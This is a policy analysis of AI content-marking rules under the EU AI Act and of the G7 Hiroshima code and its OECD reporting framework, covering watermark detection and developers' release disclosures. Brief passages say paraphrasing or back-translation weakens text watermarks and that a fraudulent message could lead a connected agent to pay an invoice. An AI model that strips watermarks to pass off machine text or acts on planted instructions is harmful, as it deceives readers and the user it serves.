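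The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported on that date that marking had become compulsory. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply, while others must persuade regulators that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list, although Article 50 applies to any system they offer in the EU.

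A signatory must put an imperceptible watermark in any text of more than 200 tokens. For images, audio and video, it must normally add signed metadata as well, which plain text cannot carry. It must also provide a free detector, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. If a signatory replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise content the signatory marked earlier.

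The code requires less than the GPAI experts asked for. It encourages model developers to supply a detector before they put a model on the market, but they don't have to demonstrate that detector before release. For text, a signatory may restrict the watermark detector to verified users such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, because the results may be misleading. A student could therefore face an accusation based on a test they cannot run. Logging, which the experts had wanted to promote, is optional and does not suffice on its own. The code also does little about open weights. Signatories that release models under open-source licences need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.

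California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 obliges large providers to offer the public a free detection tool, but only for images, video and audio.

China relies more on labels that people can see. Rules issued in 2022 required providers of "deep synthesis" services to mark their output. Since September 2025, further rules have required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead the public, as well as hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and warn readers about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. This resembles the duty that the GPAI experts proposed for social media companies. But text copied out of a chatbot loses its metadata, and the rules do not require developers to give the public a detector.

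### How well detection works in 2025 and 2026

The experts' prediction that outsiders would soon be unable to recognise AI text now looks too pessimistic. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on human writing and text from four language models. The best, a commercial detector called Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI text or AI text for human writing, even on very short passages and on text that "humaniser" tools had altered to evade detection. The open-source detector did much worse. The EU code's drafters nevertheless considered such methods too immature to satisfy the Act. They may have been too cautious, but the study covered only four models, and detection companies have to keep up with every new one.

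Anthropic has explained that its watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a model could equally well write "grey" or "overcast", a random number normally settles the choice. SynthID-Text replaces that number with one derived from a secret key and the preceding words. Unlike the scheme with green and red lists, it does not favour particular words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini model and found no significant difference in their ratings.

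That is fairly good evidence against the critics cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), who argued that watermarks must make writing worse because they influence word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the code's working group on providers, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major providers.

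The watermark is weak where only a few words could plausibly come next. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the pattern than an essay does. Anthropic expects a watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. In a 2025 study of SynthID-Text, Han and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, could make the watermark much harder to detect. Anthropic gave no error rates in its explanation, and in August 2026 it was still preparing its text detector. The GPAI experts would have wanted to see the error rates and the detector before release.

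Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to confine it to one region. Knott and colleagues predicted in 2024 that EU rules would spread this way. People outside Europe will therefore also face the problem of mixed authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. Tidying should rarely matter, because a few corrected commas add almost no text that could carry the watermark. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a scientist who writes a paper in Korean and has Claude translate it into English will get a fully watermarked text, even though all the ideas are the scientist's own. The GPAI experts suggested in 2024 that a provider could leave out the watermark when a person played a large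 part in creating the text, but Anthropic still watermarks translations.

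## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework

The Hiroshima code is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union) endorsed it on 30 October 2023. It lists 11 actions, one of which is marking AI-generated content. The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the code. The code covers more of a model's release than the OECD AI Principles do, and in more detail, but developers still decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release.

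### Why the G7 wrote a code and asked the OECD to monitor it

When G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, ChatGPT had been available for less than six months, and none of their countries had a law in force on general-purpose AI models. They launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the framework's first round of reports. In their October statement, the leaders stressed the technology's "transformative potential" and the need to manage its risks (G7, 2023).

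The G7 governments could agree on a code much faster than their parliaments could pass laws. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks organisations to follow 11 actions while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way, which allowed governments that disagreed about regulation to agree on what developers should do. The EU was about to settle a comprehensive law, whereas the United States was relying on promises that the White House had obtained from leading companies in July 2023. Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised the code for extending those promises beyond the United States. The company had an interest in this because it had made the promises and its foreign competitors had not.

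The governments also promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others. The G7 has no permanent staff and a different member chairs it each year, so it needed another organisation to do the work. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, issued under Italy's presidency, ministers committed to monitoring, and the G7 then asked the OECD to find a suitable method. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the first version on 7 February 2025, to coincide with the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had promised to submit reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application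 of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025).

### The actions that bear on release

Under Action 1, developers should test a model at several points in its life, particularly before release. They should combine their own tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would. They should test in secure environments, document what they do and deal with the problems they find.

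The G7 code also lists dangers to look for, which the OECD AI Principles had not done. Developers should consider whether a model makes it easier to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether it can find or exploit weaknesses in software. They should also consider whether it can control physical systems, copy itself or train other models. The list also includes discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. This list is more useful to a tester than the phrase "unreasonable risk", because most of its items suggest an experiment. But developers need to consider the dangers only "as appropriate", and the G7 does not specify any tests or how long outside testers should have with a model.

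After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and address those they find (Action 2). The G7 encourages them to pay or otherwise reward people who report weaknesses. These reports matter most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor their use itself.

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should cover the model's capabilities and limitations, the developer's evaluations, the model's risks to safety and society, and the results of red-teaming that tested whether it was fit to leave development. Large developers already publish most of this in system cards. The G7 lets developers judge which releases are significant and sets no deadline for the report, so a company could publish it months after launch.

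Under Action 4, developers should also share information with other companies, governments, civil society and academics about incidents, security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, while protecting intellectual property. This can be useful because a prompt that defeats one model's refusals often works on others. The G7 does not define an incident or specify which office should receive a report or how soon.

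Action 6 covers security, including the storage of model weights. Companies should limit which employees can access the weights, guard against insiders as well as outside intruders, and review these measures regularly. The action applies before release, so it deals with theft and leaks during internal use. The G7 wants to prevent "unsanctioned release", which would include the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights but not a company's own decision to post a model for download. The code gives no guidance on that decision and does not mention open-weight models.

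The G7 asks for less on marking content than the GPAI experts had proposed three months earlier. Under Action 7, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques where technically feasible. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. Developers should also "endeavor to develop" tools that let people check whether content came from a particular system. The experts wanted a working detector before release, but the code still allows a developer that has tried and failed to build one to release its model.

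The other five actions affect release less directly. Developers should adopt and disclose risk management policies (Action 5), invest in safety research (8), work on problems such as climate change and health (9), help develop technical standards (10), and protect personal data and intellectual property (11). Action 5 is the most relevant of these to release, because outsiders can compare a company's published policy with what it does when it launches a model.

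### No fixed point at which to stop

The G7 comes closest to a prohibition in the code's introduction, which states that organisations should not build or release systems in ways that weaken democracy, help terrorists or other criminals, or create "substantial risks" to people's safety, security or human rights. This wording is blunter than anything in the OECD AI Principles.

But the G7 does not define a substantial risk. To hold back a model, a developer needs to know which capability matters, how to measure it and what result is too high. For example, a company could decide not to release a model that helps untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory task, unless its safeguards withstand a specified attack. Several developers have written their own risk thresholds of this kind, but the G7 did not write one for them or ask them to adopt any.

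The code also lacks several procedural rules that could slow a release. It does not require a developer to name the person who decides whether to release a model, get approval from anyone outside the company, or wait between the end of testing and the launch. It does not mention staged release. The code applies to "the most advanced" systems, but the G7 does not define that phrase.

The G7 governments had good reasons to leave thresholds out of the code in 2023. Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were new, and a threshold that looked sensible that October might have become useless within a year. The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to review it, but the OECD's 2026 questionnaire still follows the original 11 actions.

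### How an organisation reports

An organisation that wants to report fills in an online form. Version 1, which the OECD (2025) set out in a sample report, had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections on identifying risks, managing risks (including information security), and organisational governance and incident handling had eight questions each. The other four sections covered transparency (five questions), marking content (two), safety research (four) and benefits to society (four).

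The question closest to the release decision was how the organisation tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Others concerned access to unreleased weights and how the organisation documents significant new releases. No question in version 1 covered who decides to release a model, or whether the organisation had ever delayed a release because of a test.

The organisation must answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. It should leave out confidential or proprietary data. The OECD secretariat then checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It can ask for supporting material that it will not publish, or for an extra submission between annual reports. It then publishes the report in full under the organisation's name. To stay on the list of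 participants, the organisation must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months.

The OECD does not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. If a company reports that independent experts tested its model, the secretariat checks that any link in the answer works but does not contact the experts. It does not score reports, and listing an organisation does not endorse it or certify that it follows the code. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring reports, participating organisations objected, according to Bogen and colleagues. Scores would give readers much more information, but the OECD would need staff who could judge a developer's safety tests, and companies with low scores could stop reporting.

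The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if it reports late, ignores a request for more information, submits information it knows to be inaccurate or acts inconsistently with its report. The last two grounds could be important for model releases. If a developer reported that it always completes external testing before launch and then launched a model without any, the OECD could delist it. But the secretariat does not investigate, so somebody else would probably have to expose the discrepancy. Delisting would remove the company from a web page, but the company could still sell the model.

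### Eligibility and Chinese developers

An organisation can report only if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or adheres to the OECD AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers based there cannot take part, even if many people in OECD countries use their models.

By Bogen and colleagues' count, 24 organisations had reported by late November 2025, of which nine were Japanese, seven American and none Chinese. The G7 did not restrict the code itself by nationality, so a Chinese developer could follow the 11 actions and publish its own account, but the OECD would not list it. A subsidiary in Singapore, which is a member of GPAI, might qualify, since the published rules do not define "based".

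This makes the framework less useful for choosing between models. A European company comparing an American open-weight model with a Chinese one can find a Hiroshima report on at most one of the developers. By contrast, the EU's marking duty also binds Chinese providers that serve the EU market.

The rule also excludes some of the code's supporters. The Hiroshima Process has a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region that endorse its aims. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 of those countries could not report, among them Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Eligibility was unclear for three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus), because the EU's own adherence to the Principles might cover them. The study recommended admitting every country in the group, which would still exclude Chinese developers because China is not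 a member. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept the requirement of an eligible home jurisdiction.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD released version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. *Inside AI risk management*, by OECD staff, says the new version was meant to simplify reporting, attract more kinds of organisation and take account of AI agents. Version 1 consisted mostly of open questions. Some companies answered for the whole organisation and others partly for particular models, which made their reports hard to compare. Companies that only used or adapted other developers' models struggled with questions about training.

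| | Version 1, February 2025 | Version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered questions | 39 | 31, most with follow-up questions |
| Form of answers | mainly free text | tick-boxes and free text |
| Roles | same questions for everyone | labels show which roles each question suits |
| Release decision | how tests show that a model is fit to leave development | who decides, on what evidence and with what safeguards |
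| Severe risks | how the organisation defines unreasonable risks | how it sets thresholds for unreasonable risks |
| AI agents | no specific question | questions on risks, controls and monitoring |

An organisation now begins by choosing one or more roles. Model developers train models, application developers build products on them, and deployers use those products. All three see the same questionnaire, with labels showing which questions the OECD recommends for each role. For example, it recommends the question on sources of training data for model developers, and the question on telling people that they are dealing with AI for application developers and deployers. A bank that uses a chatbot no longer has to work out how another company trained the model.

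Tick-boxes let the OECD count how many organisations report a practice, and the free-text answers describe how they carry it out. A tick alone reveals little, because two developers could both tick "independent third-party red teaming" even if one gave testers full access for a month and the other gave them a restricted version for an afternoon.

Two of the new questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* fill gaps that matter for release. Organisations have to describe how they decide to deploy a model: who has authority, what evidence and approvals they need, and which safeguards, such as phased release, must be in place. They also have to explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, or describe their general decision process if they have no formal thresholds. The OECD now asks for the stopping point that the G7 left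 out of the code, but each developer can choose its own or report that it has none.

The questions on agents cover systems that use tools and act with some autonomy, for example by sending messages or making purchases. Organisations report whether they restrict an agent's tools, require human approval for sensitive actions, log what it does and can interrupt it. They can also tick "Not currently implemented". According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy agents.

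The OECD presents version 2.0 as easier for small firms. It has eight fewer numbered questions, but it also has more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so any reduction in work comes mainly from ticking boxes and skipping what does not apply. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to report. The published list (OECD, 2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the online fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Wider participation may show how organisations use AI, but new participants that have no general-purpose model to release add little information about model release. Anthropic and Google, which had made pledges for version 1, are not on the list, though a company can report without a pledge.

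### Why a company would report

Companies have given the framework fairly warm support, partly because it leaves them in control of what they share. Business at OECD, which represents employers' and industry groups at the organisation, called it a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) stresses that companies share information voluntarily and at their own discretion. The group hoped that a common format would help governments align their expectations, making it easier for companies to work across borders.

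Salesforce, an American company that sells software and AI agents to businesses, makes a similar case. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that conflicting national rules are a main obstacle to responsible use of AI, and she sees a common framework as part of the answer. Salesforce helped to develop version 2.0 and its business customers may read its report, so it has more to gain than a developer whose users never ask about risk management.

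A Hiroshima report cannot replace the documents that national laws require, and the OECD warns that participation does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A company can, however, use the same evidence for both. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a mapping by the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which found that 80% of version 2.0's questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. Reporting should take fairly little extra work for a large developer that already prepares system cards and EU paperwork.

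Reputation is a limited incentive. A company gains from a good report only if readers can tell it from a bad one, which is difficult when nobody verifies the answers. Readers also have to know that the reports exist. When Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the AI community, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among ordinary customers is probably lower. Companies with poor practices also have reason to oppose changes that would make reports easier to compare.

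Procurement could be a stronger incentive. A government or large company could prefer suppliers that have submitted a detailed report, and a developer that refused would then lose sales. Bogen and colleagues recommend that buyers consider this. Until many buyers do, a developer risks little by not submitting one.

Participants told the OECD that reporting helped them coordinate internally, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. To answer the questions, the security, legal and research teams have to agree on who is responsible for what, and they may find tasks that no one is responsible for. This could improve a release decision even if no outsider reads the report, but the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part.

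The burden of reporting depends on the company. During the pilot for version 2.0, the OECD estimated that a report would take three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation could find and coordinate the information. That seems optimistic, especially for a small firm without compliance staff, since reports under version 1 ran to as many as 60 pages. A large developer can easily spare the time but may worry more about disclosure, since critics can quote a specific promise against it if it later rushes a launch. It can reduce this risk by describing its practices in general terms or linking to documents it has already published.

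The incentives have so far been too weak to persuade even some of the framework's supporters to report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design version 1 had submitted a report when Bogen and colleagues completed their study. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report when version 2.0 began, but only 31 reports had been submitted by the end of September 2026, so at least 20 of those organisations had not yet submitted one. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but will now include those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

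## What developers' reports have shown

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 Hiroshima reports, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The reports contain some useful detail on how companies test models and widen access to them, but they give little information about how a company decides that a particular model is ready. There is also no good evidence that reporting has led any company to delay, restrict or cancel a release.

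### Which leading developers have reported

ITEdgeNews' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI code* named the 13 companies that had promised to complete the first questionnaire. All of them did, according to the OECD's list of reports. Amazon reported last, at the end of October 2025, six months after the deadline. The table shows which of nine prominent developers had reported by 19 November 2026.

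| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April | third quarter |
| Anthropic | April | second quarter |
| Google | April | second quarter (probably) |
| Microsoft | April | third quarter |
| Amazon | October | no report |
| Cohere | no report | third quarter |
| Mistral | no report | no report |
| Meta | no report | no report |
| xAI | no report | no report |

Google's entry for 2026 is an inference. The OECD's list has an unnamed American entry for the second quarter, and Google's report of April 2025 also lacks a name.

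Anthropic was not on the list of organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0, but it reported within weeks of the launch, so a company's absence from the list did not mean it had refused. Amazon and Mistral had both pledged, but neither had reported under version 2.0 by 19 November, though they may still do so before the OECD's January cut-off. By then Amazon's only report to date will be well over a year old and overdue for renewal.

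Meta and xAI are American companies and therefore eligible, but neither has reported in either year. Meta's absence matters most for open-weight models, because people have downloaded its Llama models in very large numbers. Mistral has also posted the weights of many of its models. The reports don't explain how Meta or Mistral decides to post a model's weights.

Reporting has begun to count a little towards a company's reputation. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine developers, and a Hiroshima report was one of five signs of voluntary cooperation that they could consider. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took the top three places, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They are also the only three of the nine whose companies have reported. Meta came fourth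 without a report, and three of the others are Chinese and cannot report. This does not show that reporting makes a company safer, since a large safety staff makes it easier both to do well in the index and to fill in a questionnaire.

### What researchers found in the first round

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, compared the first 20 reports. The OECD has since given the number as 25 because five more of that year's reports arrived after publication. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting. They found that organisations had quite different reasons for taking part.

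Both studies covered only organisations that had chosen to report. Bogen and colleagues, writing for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, tried to correct for this. They reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society representatives and company staff. Their survey included people who barely knew the framework and organisations that had decided against reporting. Researchers were the largest group of respondents, so the survey is better evidence of what interested outsiders think than of what happens inside companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the study is fairly critical of large developers.

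Companies that make powerful models commonly release them in stages and set risk thresholds. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the September analysis, says that organisations use "graduated deployment" and that developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, larger companies tend to look for risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrate on their own sector.

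Companies that sold to consumers often published system cards, whereas those that sold to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. A hospital that buys a chatbot may therefore learn more about the underlying model than its patients can. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large companies had begun to use watermarks and similar tools.

Some individual reports are more concrete. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted outsiders, then to a small share of users. Google also widens access country by country and language by language, and requires further tests before people under 18 can use a product. For Gemini 1.5, some outside groups tested the model full time, while others spent one or two days a week on it. OpenAI reported that more than 100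 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch.

Other developers could learn from figures like these, and customers could use them to compare companies. But both models dated from the first half of 2024, so the figures did not show how much time testers were getting a year later. Four days before OpenAI's report came out in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate the company's newest models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Its Hiroshima report gave the testing time in months for GPT-4o but no equivalent figure for a newer model.

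Most answers contain no figures. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. A reader may learn, for instance, that a company tests its safeguards against attack, but not whether those safeguards stop 60% or 99% of attacks. Most organisations also failed to separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, which is a serious omission for a customer deciding whether to use a model today.

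The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 pages or fewer. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined company policies with material on particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as companies that use AI, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents.

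The length of a report had little to do with how powerful the organisation's models were. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists 60 pages from Microsoft, 30 from OpenAI, 28 from Google, 14 from a South Korean preparatory school and 10 from Anthropic. The researchers suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could, preferring to refer readers to documents they have already written and control. Small companies had fewer such documents and more often answered in the report itself.

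Some of the vagueness came from the questionnaire. Many questions in version 1 asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer "yes", mention a policy and stop. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

The evidence in these reports is too thin to support the OECD's optimistic conclusions. Its press release stated that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD (2025)), and its staff wrote of a "cultural shift" in which transparency was becoming the norm. But the twenty organisations had volunteered to describe their own practices, there was no earlier round for comparison, and nobody had checked the answers. The reports are a useful record of what these organisations were willing to publish in 2025, but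 they are little evidence of whether their systems had become safer or the wider industry more open.

The reports may also be better evidence of the law's influence than of the Hiroshima code's. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that organisations emphasised EU legislation when they explained what shaped their approach to AI. A company that reports good documentation may have prepared it for European regulators and then reused it for the OECD.

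### First findings from version 2.0

The first findings from version 2.0 cover the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. Nine came from France (which had none in 2025), seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. Fifteen of the organisations were new, and of these only Cohere is known mainly for developing general-purpose AI models. The others include the advertising company Criteo, the freelancer marketplace Malt and Jus Mundi, which sells legal research tools.

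Because of this mixture, the OECD's percentages for all 31 organisations mostly describe companies that build on or use other people's models. They show little about the few that decide whether to release a powerful new model.

The most detailed results so far concern the 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents, from a few internal research assistants to features in thousands of product releases. According to the OECD, 20 of them reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explained how they include agents in managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight, or 31%, described assessing the whole system, including the model's tools, the data and memory it can access, and the other software it connects to.

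The low number is a concern because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it is connected to. A model that can only answer questions may give a customer bad advice about an invoice. If the customer connects it to email and a bank account, a fraudulent message could cause it to pay the invoice. The developer can test the model before release but cannot know every tool that customers will attach to it, so customers have to assess the finished system themselves. Small companies can do this too. One micro-enterprise, a firm with fewer than ten employees, examines each AI tool for what it can reach and "what it could do without human action".

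Eight organisations described assessing whole systems, but the other 18 may also do so without having written about it, and some of the eight may do less than they claim. Still, counts are an improvement on the OECD's summaries of the first round, which used words like "many" and "several". If the OECD repeats the counts next year, readers could look for a trend, though they would have to allow for changes in who reports. Following the same organisations over time would give the cleanest comparison. Sixteen of the 25 that reported in 2025 did so again by September 2026, if the unnamed American entry is Google's, but the questionnaire changed, so their two sets of answers are difficult to match.

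### Anthropic's report and the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its most capable model, on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out seven weeks later and refers readers to the model's system card. Because the same company published both documents at about the same time, comparing them is a fair test of what a Hiroshima report adds.

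In 36 of its 39 answers, Anthropic refers the reader to its Transparency Hub, a part of its website, or to documents linked there. One of these answers, on testing whether a model is fit to leave development, is a single sentence naming the section of the website to consult. By contrast, the system card has a section on the release decision.

| | Hiroshima report, April 2025 | System card, February 2025 |
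|---|---|---|
| Who decides which safeguards the model needs | no names or positions; a pointer to company policy | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees that policy |
| Evidence | a pointer to the website | tests of six versions of the model for dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and autonomous work |
| Internal challenge | a pointer to the website | a second team reviews and criticises the testers' findings |
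| Result | none | the existing level of safeguards is enough for this model |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches safeguards to a model's abilities. In trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks related to chemical and biological weapons, people who used the model did somewhat better than people without it, but their plans still contained critical mistakes. Anthropic concluded that its existing safeguards were adequate, but warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter ones. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards. The text of the Hiroshima report does not show that the company had come close to one of its own limits.

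Anthropic can reasonably reply that it had already published the information and saw no point in repeating it. The Hiroshima form also asks about an organisation, while a system card covers one model. But a link is a poor substitute for an answer in a report that readers are supposed to compare from year to year. Anthropic updates the Transparency Hub with each new model, so the links may no longer lead to what the company was referring to in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with links in general and recommend that companies answer in the report, even if they have to copy and paste.

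OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in more detail how the company approves a launch. OpenAI says senior leaders from different parts of the business review the safety tests and safeguards before a major launch and make recommendations to management. A committee of its board oversees decisions about risk. A Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI set up with Microsoft also reviews the launch "in certain circumstances". OpenAI does not specify those circumstances or explain whether any of these groups can stop a launch that management wants.

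OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This commitment is more definite than anything in the Hiroshima code, but OpenAI took it from its own Preparedness Framework and itself decides what is sufficient.

The wording on system cards is similarly flexible. OpenAI reported that it "typically" publishes a card for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new kinds of risk. The day before the report came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Publishing a card would have been equally consistent with the report's wording.

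Google's practice was also looser than its report might suggest. Google wrote in the report on 18 April 2025 that it "regularly" published model cards, its shorter equivalent of system cards. It had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, calling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. The report does not specify whether a card should come out before the public can use a model.

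### Whether reporting has changed a release

No case has come to light in which reporting changed a company's decision about a release. Good evidence would be an account from a company or its staff linking its report to a later decision. For example, a company working out how to answer the question on who approves a release might discover that nobody has clear authority. It might then appoint someone, who delays the next model because an outside test is unfinished.

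The safeguards that leading developers describe mostly predate the questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies on dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. The framework came later, so it cannot have caused them. The Hiroshima code of October 2023 could have encouraged the later policies, but the companies were also under pressure from the White House, the British government and their own staff.

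There is better evidence that reporting has improved how developers organise their work internally. Participants have told the OECD, for example, that it led to a clearer division of responsibilities, which several of them had not expected. But in the OECD's summaries, none of them describes a launch that changed as a result.

Researchers have hardly looked for an effect of reporting on releases. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether doing so had helped change their internal policies ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), but asked nothing about releases. They recommend that companies explain how their processes have changed, whether because of the framework or for other reasons, and distinguish existing measures from plans. Until companies do so, outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of reporting from other influences.

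The lack of evidence is therefore only a moderately strong reason to think that reporting has no effect. Companies rarely explain why they postponed a model, and an employee might use the prospect of a public report to win an argument that outsiders never hear about. But a large effect would be harder to miss. If reporting regularly delayed launches, companies would have reason to complain about it, yet their complaints are about unclear questions and the time it takes to fill in the form.

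Recent trends among the biggest developers do not suggest a strong effect either. In July 2026 Axios reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the world's largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Some of those companies were taking part in the framework. Participation evidently did not stop them from weakening their commitments, though they might have weakened them further without it.

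Companies can also disclose a great deal outside the framework. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026 revealing that it had developed but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Readers would learn far more about how Anthropic thinks about release from that report than from the ten pages it gave the OECD in 2025.

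### The case for peer learning

Defenders of the framework argue that companies can learn from one another's reports and develop shared habits as a result. They do not usually claim that it stops dangerous releases. OECD staff point out that the reports give companies concrete examples of how their peers manage risk, and they suggest regular workshops to discuss them. A start-up preparing its first public model could copy the order in which Google widens access, or ask outside testers to examine several versions of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It would not have to invent a process or hire a consultant to find one.

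The argument is strongest for companies of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have other ways to learn from each other, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. They can discuss things there that they would never put in a public report. A smaller developer outside the forum has fewer sources, so even a general description may help it. But it is also less likely to have a model whose release could do great damage.

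Peer learning also explains why participants object so strongly to ranking. They told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty. If one company admits that its outside testers had too little time and another writes only that it values external testing, a careless ranking might put the second company first. Other companies would then learn to write like the second. This is a good argument against crude scores but a weaker one against checking facts, such as whether an outside test took place and how long it lasted, because checking would help the honest company. As a modest step in this direction, Bogen and colleagues propose that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings.

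Another defence of the reports is that they can help governments. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* presents the common template as a baseline for accountability and argues that voluntary disclosures can become a body of evidence for policymakers. For example, if most leading developers report that they release models in stages, a legislator who wants to require staged release can cite those reports against the objection that it is impractical. The reports would then affect releases indirectly, through a law.

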